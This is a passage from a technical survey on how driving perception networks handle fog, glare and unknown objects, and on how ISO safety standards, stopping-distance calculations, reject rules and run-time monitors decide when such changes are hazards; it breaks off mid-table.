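Bai and colleagues prove a version of this for two classes. Let g be the difference between the two logits, whose sign decides the predicted class. Suppose each shifted image lies less than δ from a training image of the same class in feature space, and g changes by at most L per unit of distance. If η is below −log 2 − Lδ/2, then |g| is greater than Lδ for every training image. Moving from a training image to a shifted image within δ of it changes g by less than Lδ, so the predicted class stays the same. With L = 2 and δ = 3, for example, η has to be below −3.69.

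The proof does not cover unknown objects. It sets the two logits to g/2 and −g/2, which keeps the energy at or below −log 2, so the detector would accept every input, including an unknown object such as a kangaroo.

The main experiment used CIFAR-10 photographs. Half of the unlabelled images were CIFAR-10 pictures with added random noise, and a tenth were house numbers, which served as the unknown class. The last column gives the share of house numbers accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images.

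| Training method | Accuracy, noisy images | Accuracy, clean images | House numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.05% | 94.84% | 35.59% |
| Outlier Exposure | 37.61% | 94.68% | 0.84% |
| Energy training with outliers | 20.74% | 90.22% | 0.86% |
| WOODS | 52.76% | 94.86% | 2.11% |
| SCONE, η = −2 | 58.47% | 95.00% | 3.19% |
| SCONE, η = −10 | 84.69% | 94.65% | 10.86% |
| SCONE, η = −20 | 84.57% | 94.81% | 19.04% |

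The two methods that accept the fewest house numbers are also the least accurate on noisy images. Their accuracy on clean images is barely lower, so a developer who tests only in good conditions would miss the problem. With a margin of −10, SCONE beats ordinary training on both tasks, but it accepts about five times as many house numbers as WOODS. With a margin of −20, it accepts even more without becoming more accurate.

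On 100 ImageNet classes, SCONE classified 65.34% of noisy images correctly, compared with 44.46% for WOODS, but it also accepted 27.13% of unknown images, compared with 10.50% for WOODS.

SCONE's gain depends on having unlabelled images of the conditions it must handle. When those images included no noisy ones, its accuracy on noisy images was 76.52%, only 1.5 points above ordinary training. The fleet therefore has to record fog before SCONE can learn from it. One in ten of the unlabelled images also showed an unknown object, far more than a car would normally record.

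Bai and colleagues report two of the three figures that a tester needs, accuracy under shift and the detection of unknown classes on clean images. They do not report the third, which is how many noisy images of known classes the detector flags, although a plot shows that SCONE brings the energies of noisy and clean images closer together.

### Why detecting and generalizing can conflict

Outlier Exposure collapsed in the last table because its training treated noisy pictures of known classes as outliers. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Best of Both Worlds* that the problem can arise even when every training outlier really is an unknown object.

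Many detectors are trained to assign equal probability to every class when given an unknown object. But to label foggy images well, a network has to stay confident on inputs that differ from its training data. If the network represents foggy pedestrians and unknown objects similarly, training it to have low confidence on one also lowers its confidence on the other.

Zhang and colleagues express this as a lower limit on the error under covariate shift:

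error on shifted images ≥ C − √2 × √(detection loss − log K) − 2d

The error is the average cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. K is the number of classes and C is a constant. The detection loss measures how far the outputs on unknown objects are from flat, and reaches its minimum, log K, when they are flat. d measures how differently networks of the given type can behave on shifted images and on unknown objects.

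For the kangaroo in the first softmax example, with logits of 4, 2.5 and 1, the detection loss is 1.74, which exceeds log 3 (1.10) by 0.64. The middle term is √2 × √0.64, or about 1.13. If all unknown objects gave this output and training made it flat, the term would fall to zero and the lower limit on the error would rise by 1.13.

Raising the lower limit on the error does not have to raise the error itself, which may already be well above that limit. The result is useful only if d is small. Zhang and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that unknown objects are so varied that some will resemble known ones. That is reasonable for a deer and a horse in fog, but a flexible network may still learn to treat most unknown objects differently from known objects in fog. In that case d is large and the formula rules out very few error values.

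The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. Every earlier detector in the comparison that involved special training, including SCONE, was less accurate on shifted images than an ordinary network. Some lost about 15% of their accuracy under slight noise. SCONE had beaten ordinary training in Bai and colleagues' own tests. A difference in the unlabelled images may explain the conflicting results, because SCONE's gain depended heavily on them.

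The proposed fix, Decoupled Uncertainty Learning (DUL), divides uncertainty by its source. Data uncertainty comes from overlapping classes or bad labels, model uncertainty from too few training images, and distributional uncertainty from differences between the training images and those seen in use. An earlier Bayesian detector raised the overall uncertainty on unknown objects, which also pushed the class probabilities closer together. DUL trains separate uncertainties for detecting unknown classes and for classifying images changed by weather, lighting or the sensor, so the network can flag a kangaroo as unfamiliar without lowering its confidence about a pedestrian in fog.

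Zhang and colleagues report that DUL detected unknown classes better than earlier methods and lost no accuracy under shift. If this holds up, the conflict comes from using one number for two purposes, not from detection in general. But they measured only accuracy on clean images, accuracy on shifted images and the share of unknown images accepted. As with SCONE, these do not measure how often the detector flags a correctly labelled image in bad weather.

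### Training on generated road scenes

*Generalize or Detect?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the same conflict in semantic segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel of a road scene. Networks trained to cope with new surroundings often missed unknown objects, sometimes more often than networks without that training. Networks trained to find unknown objects assigned too much uncertainty to known objects whose appearance had changed.

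Combining the two kinds of training did not fully solve this. Methods for coping with new surroundings mostly alter the whole image, as a change of weather does, while methods for finding unknown objects alter single objects. The combined network therefore learned to treat any odd-looking object as unknown, and it assigned high uncertainty to cars in unusual colours and pedestrians in unusual clothes.

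Gao and colleagues' solution is to generate training images in which both kinds of change occur together:

1. They take the label map of a training image, which records the class of every pixel, and paste in the outline of an unknown object.
2. An image generator, ControlNet, draws a new street scene that follows the map. A text prompt sets the place, time of day and weather, and names the pasted object.
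3. Other segmentation networks check the result. The developer discards images in which the object is missing or looks like a known class.

The generator draws the whole scene at once, so the unknown object has the same light and weather as the street around it. Older methods paste in a photograph of an object, and a network can learn to spot the paste marks instead of the object.

The network then needs an uncertainty score that weather doesn't affect. Gao and colleagues start from an existing score, such as energy, and give it its own adjustable weights. They train it on pairs of pixels to score unknown objects higher than known ones by a set margin, in both the original and generated images. They also add a penalty when known objects score much higher in a generated image than in its original.

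Suppose the margin is 5, a kangaroo pixel scores 8 and a pedestrian pixel in generated fog scores 6. The gap is 2, which is 3 short of the margin, so the penalty is 3 and training pushes the two scores apart. If the kangaroo pixel still scores 8, the penalty is zero once the pedestrian pixel scores 3 or less.

The training has two stages. The first adjusts only the weights of the uncertainty score. The second also adjusts the features, using the same comparisons and the usual training on class labels. Because the generator sometimes produces images that do not match the map, the second stage ignores the generated pixels where the network's error is largest. This removes many bad labels, but it could also remove valid pixels that are hard to label, such as those showing a faint pedestrian in fog.

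Gao and colleagues tested the method on four road benchmarks that contain unknown objects and changed surroundings. They report that it found unknown objects and labelled known ones better than earlier methods did. One of the benchmarks, ACDC-POC, adds unknown objects to the driving scenes of ACDC. The method also worked with two types of segmentation network.

### Adapting the detector during operation

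The methods so far all finish learning before the car sets off. DART, proposed in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, adjusts the detector during use. It relies on known and unknown objects sharing the same weather. Fog moves the features of a pedestrian (known) and a kangaroo (unknown) away from their clear-day positions, but the two may still be far apart. DART is designed to track both groups as they move.

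It keeps two *prototypes*, one for known and one for unknown classes. Each prototype is an average feature vector. The method processes images in batches, normally 200 at a time, as follows:

1. For the first batch, it splits the images into two groups by maximum softmax probability and averages the features of each group.
2. For each later batch, it measures every image's distance a to the known prototype and b to the unknown one. The score is b/(a + b), so an image at distance 2 from the known prototype and 6 from the unknown one scores 0.75.
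3. It splits the batch at the threshold that best separates the scores into two groups, drops images unusually far from their prototype, and averages the features of the rest.
4. Each new prototype is 80% of the old one plus 20% of the new average.
5. Every tenth batch, it checks whether the two prototypes have swapped places, using the softmax probabilities as a guide, and swaps them back if necessary.

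DART does this at several layers and averages the scores, because blur and noise damage different layers. It needs no labels or training images, and it adds about 0.02% to the network's computation.

The tests applied 15 corruptions, including fog and snow, at the highest severity to both known and unknown images. When the known images came from ImageNet, DART's average AUROC was 89.05%, compared with 80.01% for ODIN, the next best method, and 72.81% for maximum softmax probability. DART's AUROC ranged from 99.43% when the unknown images were textures to 66.63% when they came from ImageNet-O, a set of natural images chosen to be difficult. When the known images came from CIFAR-100, DART's AUROC was 77.69%, below the 83.56% of OODD, another method that adapts during use.

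Half of the images in each test batch belonged to unknown classes. When only one in ten did, DART's AUROC fell to 70.31%. Starting with five balanced batches and updating the prototypes more slowly raised it to 96.21%. With the same changes, AUROC rose to 89.20% when one image in a hundred was unknown. If ten in every 100,000 images from a road showed a kangaroo, about 49 of every 50 batches would contain none. DART would still split those batches in two, so its "unknown" prototype could drift towards the strangest images of known objects, such as pedestrians in the thickest fog.

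DART also depends heavily on the assumption that known and unknown images share the same weather. When known images had the most severe corruption and unknown images had the mildest, the AUROC fell to 0.29%, meaning DART ranked nearly every pair of known and unknown images the wrong way round. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* considers such a split unlikely within one environment. That is plausible for whole images taken moments apart, but less so for single objects, because fog hides distant things more than near ones. A frame can easily show a faint pedestrian far away and a clear kangaroo close by.

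If the weather changes faster than the prototypes update, the detector temporarily uses averages from the old conditions. At ten frames a second, a batch of 200 frames takes 20 seconds. After a sudden change, the old weather makes up 33% of each prototype after five batches and 9% after eleven, which takes nearly four minutes. A car that left a tunnel into bright sun would be kilometres away by then. The slower updates that help with rare unknown objects keep 95% of the old prototype each time, so the same adjustment takes about 45 batches, or 15 minutes.

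An outdated prototype does not always ruin the score, because the score depends only on relative distances. DART continued to perform well when the test switched abruptly from one corruption to another and then stayed there. It also reached 92.70% when every batch mixed all 15 corruptions, though ODIN reached 92.16%. Neither test changed the conditions again before the prototypes had adapted.

Swapping the two prototypes does more harm than a delay, because the detector then accepts unknown objects and rejects known ones. In tests with CIFAR-100 and textures, the prototypes were swapped under several corruptions, including snow and fog, and performance jumped once the check corrected the swap. Under one type of noise, the check corrected it at the 20th batch, which would be almost seven minutes of driving. Updating after every image would shorten these delays, but in tests on clean images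 it lowered the AUROC on scene photographs from 96.31% to 76.12%, even after starting with 200 images.

DART does not change the network's weights, so it cannot correct a wrong label. If the network mistakes a pedestrian in fog for a cyclist, even a perfect version of DART would accept the output, because both are known classes. Other methods adapt the network during use, for example by adjusting it to make its predictions more confident. This can help with pedestrians in fog, but by Zhang and colleagues' argument, it may also make the network more confident about kangaroos.

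### What remains difficult on the road

Severe corruption still weakens detectors built on large modern networks. On CLIP, the AUROC of the detector LoCoOp fell from 97.14% on clean images to 84.18% under the 15 corruptions. DART's AUROC fell only from 99.65% to 96.30%, but half of the images again contained unknown objects.

These figures come from photographs with a single label each and software-made corruption, so they are weak evidence about driving. The artificial fog in ImageNet-C does not thicken with distance as real fog does. SCONE's main results concern random noise, which resembles a poor sensor in low light more than rain or glare. A developer needs recordings from the car's own cameras to estimate how many pedestrians a driving network will miss at a visibility of 60 metres.

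In Gao and colleagues' results, networks that had learned to cope with a change of weather across the whole image still had trouble with known objects that looked unusual. This suggests checking such objects first. A pedestrian in a rain cape or a car covered in snow combines both changes, and a test set that only adds fog to ordinary street scenes would include no such cases.

When fog, glare or dirt completely hides part of a scene, more training cannot help, so the system needs another source of information, such as radar, or has to flag the region.

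## Deciding when a change of appearance is a hazard

Before paying for a better network or a new alarm, a developer has to work out which changes of appearance can get a person hurt. How much an image differs from the training data is a poor guide to this. A replacement camera with a green tint changes every pixel, but the network may still detect pedestrians from as far away as before. Thin haze may look like a smaller change but hide a distant pedestrian until the car is too close to stop.

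Safety engineers treat a covariate shift as a hazard if the errors it causes can make the whole car behave dangerously, however familiar or strange the images look. This definition is useful only if a developer can trace how a shift such as fog could lead to injury and quantify the risk.

### The conditions a developer designs for

Developers specify the conditions an automated car is meant for in its operational design domain (ODD). The term comes from J3016, in which the engineering association SAE defines the levels of driving automation. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), usually called ISO 34503, gives developers a common list of attributes for describing an ODD. The list covers fixed scenery such as roads and junctions, environmental conditions such as rainfall and illumination, and moving things such as traffic and the car itself.

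An ODD that includes a broad attribute also includes everything under it. If a system can cope only with rain below 2.5 mm per hour, the ODD should give that figure, because "rain" alone would include a cloudburst. Limits can depend on each other. In one of ISO's examples, a car may drive at up to 70 km/h when it is dry but only 40 km/h in rain. A limit can also include a duration, such as two minutes of heavy rain. BSI's *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023* (2025) offers free guidance on writing these descriptions.

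In ISO 34503, the *target operational domain* is the set of conditions in the place where the car will work. If a town has 20 foggy mornings a year, fog is part of the target domain there, whether or not the developer included it in the ODD. If the ODD excludes fog, the car needs a way to recognise that it is leaving its ODD and a safe way to respond.

An ODD records the conditions the developer has decided the system can handle, and that decision can be wrong. For example, an ODD can include fog even if the network can't find pedestrians in it.

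### From fog to harm

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), deals with systems that can cause harm even though nothing in them has broken. It applies when a working camera's range is too short in fog, or when a network mislabels what the camera shows. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a loose camera connection.

The standard describes a chain of causes, which for the foggy pedestrian might run as follows:

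1. *Triggering condition.* Fog reduces visibility to 100 m.
2. *Functional insufficiency.* The fog exposes a weakness that the system already had. This may be a technical limit, such as a network that can't find pedestrians more than 50 m away in such fog. It may also be a gap in the specification, if nobody stated how far the car has to see.
3. *Output insufficiency.* The perception system leaves a pedestrian 60 m away out of its description of the road.
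4. *Hazardous behaviour.* The car continues at 90 km/h.
5. *Harm.* The car hits the pedestrian because nobody regains control in time.

Glare follows the same chain. Low sun whites out part of the camera image, and the network misses a pedestrian there. Glare can also make the network mistake a reflection for a vehicle, so the car brakes hard in front of a lorry. ISO gives a similar example, in which an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead.

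The chain can break at any step. If a car also has radar, and it brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, glare that blinds the camera may not change how the car behaves. ISO 21448 calls the camera's weakness a *multiple-point* functional insufficiency if it leads to hazardous behaviour only in combination with weaknesses elsewhere. In a car that relies on the camera alone, the same weakness is *single-point*. The glare is far more dangerous in that car, even though the images and the network's errors are identical in both.

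Under the standard, fog remains a *potential* triggering condition until someone shows that it can trigger a reaction that contributes to hazardous behaviour. None of these definitions refers to the training data. A developer can still use gaps in that data to decide what to test first, since a network that was never trained on foggy images may well fail on them. But such a gap is only a reason to suspect fog, and the developer still has to show what the car does in it.

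### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends this approach to components that use AI, mainly machine learning. It proposes a causal model of how insufficiencies arise inside an AI system and uses the model to derive safety requirements and ways to reduce the risk.

These requirements are based partly on a definition of the *input space*, the range of inputs the AI component has to process. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the other sources, including the safety requirements that the vehicle's designers assign to the AI system and any insufficiencies found during operation. For a car whose ODD includes fog down to 150 m visibility, the developer would have to specify how such fog affects the camera's images and how well the network must perform on them.

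The 2024 ISO draft has an annex with separate headings for out-of-distribution data and distributional shift, each with its mitigation. The same annex covers calibrating a model's confidence and monitoring its environment. The published document also has a chapter on operation, which includes collecting field data and retraining and revalidating the model.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes ISO/PAS 8800 as a direct response to the unpredictable behaviour of learned components on novel or out-of-distribution inputs. But under that standard, the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle analyse hazards and risks, so a measured distribution shift doesn't count as a hazard until they have traced its effects.

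*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that the acceptable risk for the vehicle has already been converted into error rates for the AI component. According to the paper, this hasn't been done for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself but a person has to take over on request. ISO currently lists ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision.

### Finding the point where fog becomes dangerous

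For a simple function, a developer can work out the missing requirement directly. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that must not collide with people. Its engineers turn that aim into a check on whether its braking distance is shorter than the distance to any obstacle its laser senses. For a car in fog, the equivalent procedure has four steps:

1. Measure how well the perception system performs as the fog gets thicker.
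2. Calculate the performance that the driving function needs.
3. Find the fog density at which the measured performance drops below the required performance.
4. Set the operating limit on the safe side of that point, with a margin.

The first step requires a measure relevant to driving, such as the *reliable detection distance*, which is the greatest distance within which the system finds at least a stated share of pedestrians. Average accuracy over all images is unsuitable because it mixes pedestrians at 20 m with pedestrians at 100 m.

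That share should come from the acceptable risk. ISO 21448 calls this an *acceptance criterion* and gives the example of one accident per X km, derived from traffic statistics. Suppose a developer accepts one collision with a pedestrian per 10 million km driven in fog, and the car has to stop for a pedestrian once every 100,000 km. The car then has to stop 100 times for each collision allowed, so the system has to detect 99% of these pedestrians in time. These figures are illustrative, and a real criterion would probably be much stricter.

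To show with 95% confidence that the system reaches 99%, the developer needs about 300 independent encounters without a miss. At one encounter per 100,000 km, collecting them in ordinary driving would take 30 million km in fog. The developer will therefore need staged tests, for example with dummies on a test track, and some evidence that the staged fog affects the sensors as real fog does.

### The same fog at different speeds

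The required detection distance is the distance the car needs to stop. If the car travels at speed v, takes time t to react and brakes with deceleration a, that distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

If a car has a reaction time of 0.5 s and decelerates at 6 m/s², then at 90 km/h (25 m/s) it travels 12.5 m before it starts to brake and another 52.1 m while braking, so it needs about 65 m to stop.

If fog reduces the reliable detection distance from 120 m to 50 m, the car may no longer stop in time at 90 km/h. Setting d to 50 m and solving for v gives about 78 km/h. Below that speed, the car can stop within the distance at which it reliably detects a pedestrian, so the fog no longer causes this hazard.

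The table extends the example to other fog densities, using invented detection distances. The last column uses four fifths of each detection distance, which leaves a margin for dark clothing, slow reactions and measurement errors.

| Visibility | Reliable detection distance | Highest speed without a margin | Highest speed with a margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 120 m | 126 km/h | 112 km/h |
| 300 m | 100 m | 114 km/h | 101 km/h |
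| 150 m | 75 m | 98 km/h | 86 km/h |
| 100 m | 50 m | 78 km/h | 69 km/h |
| 60 m | 30 m | 58 km/h | 51 km/h |

A car that has to travel at 90 km/h needs visibility of roughly 130 m for its measured detection distance to reach the required distance, assuming detection distance changes evenly between the rows. Adding the margin raises this minimum to about 185 m. The developer could write that limit into the ODD or, as in ISO's rain example, let the car drive at a lower speed in thicker fog.

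The same image can be dangerous for one car and harmless for another. Suppose the network misses a pedestrian 60 m away in fog. A car at 90 km/h is already too close to stop in time. A car at 70 km/h needs only 41 m, so it can still stop if the network detects the pedestrian at 50 m. The image, the network, the error and the distance from the training data are the same in both cases. ISO 21448 accounts for this by including the vehicle's speed and sensing capabilities among the conditions in the operational design domain (ODD).

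The harm also depends on how far the car is outside its limit. If the car detects a pedestrian 50 m away, it hits them at about 19 km/h when travelling at 80 km/h, and at about 48 km/h when travelling at 90 km/h. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so the extra 10 km/h raises the risk far more than the small difference in speed suggests.

Weather can also lengthen the stopping distance. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs about 91 m to stop from 90 km/h. With a detection distance of 50 m, its highest safe speed falls from 78 to 65 km/h. A developer who measures only the network's performance in fog would miss this effect.

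The duration of glare matters as well as its strength. A car at 90 km/h in clear weather detects a pedestrian at 120 m and needs 65 m to stop, so it can travel 55 m, or 2.2 seconds, before it has to brake. If glare blinds the camera just as the pedestrian comes into range, the car can still stop in time after one second of glare but not after three.

These calculations assume that the pedestrian was visible all along. If someone steps out from behind a van 30 m away, the car can't stop from 90 km/h in any weather. The calculations also ignore false detections, such as a reflection that the network takes for a vehicle. The developer has to measure a separate curve for those and compare it with the rate of needless braking that the traffic behind can tolerate.

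### Comparing the cost of an error with the cost of a rejection

The stopping-distance calculation sets a limit for a whole condition. To decide whether to trust a single output, a system can use the *reject option*, a rule usually credited to the engineer C. K. Chow. It rejects an output when

probability of error × cost of an error > cost of rejecting

If an error has a loss of 100 and a rejection has a loss of 1, the system should reject any output with more than a 1% chance of being wrong. This matches the earlier limit for losses of 99 and 1, because rejecting a wrong output now has a loss of 1, so it reduces the loss by only 99.

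The loss from an error depends on what the car is doing. Missing a pedestrian 60 m away might carry a loss of 100 at 90 km/h but only 5 at 40 km/h, because the slower car has plenty of time to detect them later. If the loss from rejecting stays at 1, the acceptable probability of error rises from 1% to 20%. A fixed threshold on the network's confidence is therefore either too lax at high speed or too strict at low speed.

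Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, extend the rule to inputs that may show something the network has no label for. They show that, when the costs and distributions are known, the best policy is to accept an input x if

r(x) + (ε₂ − ε₃) × π/(1 − π) × g(x) < ε₁

Here r(x) is the network's expected loss if the input is in-distribution (ID), and π is the share of inputs that are out-of-distribution (OOD). g(x) is the ratio of the input's probability among OOD inputs to its probability among ID inputs. The losses are ε₁ for rejecting an ID input, ε₂ for accepting an OOD input and ε₃ for rejecting an OOD input. If there are no OOD inputs, π is zero and the formula becomes the ordinary reject option.

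Suppose one image in 10,000 shows an unknown object, every rejection has a loss of 1, and every error or accepted unknown object has a loss of 100. For a pedestrian in clear air with a 0.2% probability of error, r(x) is 0.2. The system should accept the output unless the image is more than about 80 times as probable given an unknown object as given a known one. For a pedestrian in fog with a 0.9% probability of error, r(x) is 0.9, and the threshold drops to about 10. The fog alone does not justify rejection here, but much weaker evidence of an unknown object does when there is fog.

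This calculation counts fog as in-distribution, so fog affects the decision by changing the probability of error. If the developer counts fog as OOD, as some of the benchmark rules do, the formula assigns a penalty of 100 to every accepted foggy image, including those the network labels correctly. That penalty is reasonable for an image of a kangaroo, but it overstates the danger of accepting an image of a pedestrian in fog.

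Franc and colleagues recommend scoring r(x) and g(x) separately, then combining the scores. They compared several detectors on artificial data, requiring each to accept at least 70% of ID inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs. The combined detector had an error rate of 13.3% on the ID inputs it accepted, compared with 15.7% for a detector that used only the OOD score. A detector that used only the expected error couldn't meet the requirements.

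They also admit that the costs are hard to set because they often come in different units, such as injuries and minutes of delay. As an alternative, they suggest fixing the share of ID inputs the system must accept and the share of OOD inputs it may accept, then minimising errors within those limits. This avoids having to weigh injuries against delay, though someone still has to justify the chosen percentages.

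### Why the rule needs trustworthy probabilities

The cost rule works only if the system's reported probabilities of error are accurate. A network is *calibrated* if these probabilities match how often it is wrong, so that about 0.5% of the outputs to which it gives a 0.5% chance of error are wrong. Developers usually check calibration on images like the training images. When the weather changes, the network may make more errors while still reporting a low chance of error, just as the digit classifier reported high confidence on random noise.

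Suppose each accepted error carries a loss of 100, each rejected output carries a loss of 1, and a network gives each of 10,000 outputs a 0.5% chance of error. In clear weather, 50 are wrong, so the system is right to accept them all, for a loss of 5,000 instead of the 10,000 from rejecting them. In fog, the network still reports 0.5%, but 500 outputs are wrong. Accepting them now produces a loss of 50,000, five times the loss from rejecting them, but the system still accepts them because its rule uses the reported 0.5%.

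A developer can reduce this problem by measuring the error rate separately at each level of fog. If the car can estimate visibility without relying on the network, it can use the measured error rate for that visibility to decide whether to reject an image. This treats easy and hard images in the same fog alike, but it prevents the network's confidence from overriding the measurements. It also requires a lot of data. If an error is 10,000 times as bad as a rejection, the error rate must be no higher than 0.01%, and showing with 95% confidence that a level of fog meets that limit takes about 30,000 independent cases without an error.

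Measured error rates also help with errors that leave no output to check. A classifier gives a probability for every image, but when a network misses a pedestrian, there may be no uncertain "pedestrian" detection for the system to reject. The developer therefore has to apply the rule to the region or the whole frame, using the chance that the network has missed someone in those conditions.

### Hard cases

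Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish the conditions in the ODD from the part of them that the model has learned. In their example, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the ODD of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside it, but the network may not recognise the sign because it appeared in too few training images or because training failed to teach it. The same mismatch can occur with weather, where a model may not have learned some conditions inside the ODD and may have learned others outside it.

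**The condition is inside the ODD, but the model fails.** Suppose the ODD allows daylight and light rain, but the network misses pedestrians when low sun reflects off a wet road. A monitor that checks only light level and rainfall raises no alarm, because both are within limits. If missing the pedestrians can lead to a collision, the failure is a hazard, even if the training data contains many sunny images and many rainy ones.

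The developer can improve the system or restrict its use, and ISO 21448 covers both. An ODD can restrict combinations of conditions, so the developer doesn't have to exclude all rain. A rule against driving with low sun on a wet road may be enough, provided the car can recognise that combination. Leaving the ODD unchanged would be hard to defend, because its users would keep relying on a claim that the developer knows to be false.

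**The condition is outside the ODD, but the model still performs well.** Suppose the ODD ends at a visibility of 185 m, and the car enters fog with 140 m visibility. Its network detects every pedestrian at 80 m, which is enough to stop from 90 km/h. The car has done nothing hazardous, but nobody has shown that the network will detect the next pedestrian in time, and Hodge and colleagues note that safety guarantees can't be assumed to hold outside the ODD. Even 100 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%.

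The car should therefore respect the limit while driving, even if its network seems to be working well. ISO 34503 says that a system about to leave its ODD should prompt the user to take over, move towards a stop or switch to a mode with reduced performance. Afterwards, the developer can use the recordings as evidence for extending the ODD. If the car often leaves its ODD in fog that it could handle, the lost availability is a good reason to run more tests.

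Some changes in appearance have no clear start. Hodge and colleagues mention sensor mountings that degrade and let a camera vibrate more. Fine scratches can also accumulate on a lens so slowly that each week's images look almost the same as the last week's. ISO 21448 allows for triggering conditions that build up gradually, but a developer still has to decide when the drift has become a hazard.

The stopping-distance calculation can supply that point. Suppose the reliable detection distance in clear weather starts at 120 m and shrinks by half a metre a week. A car at 90 km/h needs 65 m to stop, or 81 m with the one-fifth margin. The car starts to lose that margin after about 79 weeks and can no longer stop in time after about 111. A monitor that compares each month with the previous one would measure a loss of only about 2 m each month and might never raise an alarm. It has to compare current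 performance with what the developer measured when approving the car.

Drift can become dangerous sooner in bad weather. After 48 weeks, the car has lost 24 m of detection range, a fifth of the original, and can still stop easily in clear air at 90 km/h. If it also loses a fifth of its range in fog, its detection distance at 100 m visibility falls from 50 m to 40 m. The car needs 47 m to stop at 75 km/h, so fog that was safe at that speed when the camera was new is now a hazard. The developer should repeat the fog tests with worn sensors, or set the margin large enough to cover the wear expected before the next inspection.

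## Monitoring for the changes that must be flagged

A limit in the ODD, such as a minimum visibility of 185 m, is useful only if the car can detect when it has crossed that limit. A *run-time monitor* does this by checking during operation whether the system should rely on the perception network's output. The changes a monitor can detect depend largely on what it measures.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, divide monitors into three kinds by what they observe:

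- An *ODD monitor* checks measured conditions, such as visibility, time of day or position, against the limits in the ODD.
- An *OOD monitor* compares the input with the training data, without using the perception network.
- An *OMS monitor* checks the perception network's internal features or outputs for signs that the input is out-of-model-scope, meaning that the network gets it wrong.

Under this scheme, most methods known as OOD detectors, including the maximum softmax probability and the Mahalanobis score, are OMS monitors. Dario and colleagues reclassify them because an unusual feature can come from an unusual image or from the network misreading an ordinary one, and the score does not distinguish the two cases.

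### What each kind can detect

An ODD monitor can detect any change for which the developer has set a limit and fitted a sensor. Its rules are simple, so engineers can verify them far more easily than a neural network. The monitor misses changes that nobody listed, such as mud on the lens, and errors that occur within the limits.

An OOD monitor works without a list of conditions. If it measures the brightness and sharpness of the whole image, it can detect darkness, overexposure and blur, even when nobody anticipated the cause of the blur. It is likely to miss small changes, because a kangaroo that fills 1% of the image barely alters the average brightness. Detecting the kangaroo requires a monitor that represents the content of the image. No OOD monitor can determine whether the network still performs well in fog, because it does not use the network.

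An OMS monitor can in principle accept the foggy images that the network handles and reject the others, but fog can distort the features and scores the monitor relies on.

Slow wear of a lens may escape all three kinds. Detecting it takes a monitor that collects evidence over days or weeks.

### Three monitors on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues built one monitor of each kind for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The network, a small version of the object detector YOLOv5, draws a box around the runway. They counted its output as wrong if it missed the runway or if the area shared by its box and the true box was less than 70% of the area the two boxes cover together.

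The ODD has four conditions. The runway must have distinctive markings and be fully visible, the aircraft must be inside the *landing cone* of exactly one runway, and it must be clear daylight without fog, rain or other bad weather. An aircraft is inside the landing cone when it is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path of 2.2° to 3.8° and within 4° of the centre line. Its roll and yaw can be up to 10° either way, and its pitch must be between −8° and 0°.

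The monitors work in sequence:

1. The ODD monitor rejects an image if the aircraft's position or attitude is outside the landing cone.
2. The OOD monitor calculates four properties of the image: brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. For each property, the researchers fitted a curve to the training images and cut off the extremes, for example the outermost 1%. The monitor rejects an image if any property is beyond its limits.
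3. The OMS monitor works like Outside-the-Box, one of the monitors that Guérin and colleagues compared. It uses the features behind each detected runway, taken from the last layer before the output, and rejects the output if they fall outside the boxes drawn around groups of correct training detections.

The training images came from LARD, a set of synthetic landing images made with Google Earth Studio. The researchers kept only the 7,868 of its 12,212 training images that were inside the landing cone. They tested on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, and made fifteen altered versions of this test set by adding brightness, fog, noise and two kinds of blur, each at three levels of severity.

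They graded the monitors with three measures, each a share of all test images:

- *Safety gain* is the share of images on which the network is wrong and the monitor rejects the output.
- *Residual hazard* is the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor accepts the output.
- *Availability cost* is the share on which the network is right and the monitor rejects the output.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the network's error rate, so a safety gain of 4% is excellent if the network is wrong on 5% of images and poor if it is wrong on 50%. The table shows the results on the unaltered images, and its last column can be calculated from the others.

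| Monitors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of rejected outputs that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would have about 20% in the last column. The ODD and OOD monitors barely beat that, while the OMS monitor did nearly twice as well. With all three monitors, the system rejected 41% of the images, and 17.7% of accepted outputs were wrong. With the OMS monitor alone, it rejected 11%, and 18.1% of accepted outputs were wrong. On ordinary images, the other two monitors therefore greatly reduced availability and made accepted outputs hardly more trustworthy.

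Dario and colleagues argue that the monitors complement one another, because the combined safety gain is close to the sum of the separate gains. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because even monitors that rejected images at random would have gains that nearly add up. Three monitors with these catch rates that rejected images independently would together catch about 51% of the errors, and the real ones caught 48%.

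The altered images gave a very different result. All figures below are shares of the images in that row.

| Alteration | Network wrong | OOD monitor: safety gain | OOD monitor: availability cost | OMS monitor: safety gain | OMS monitor: availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24.2% | 8.9% | 31.1% | 5.0% | 7.6% |
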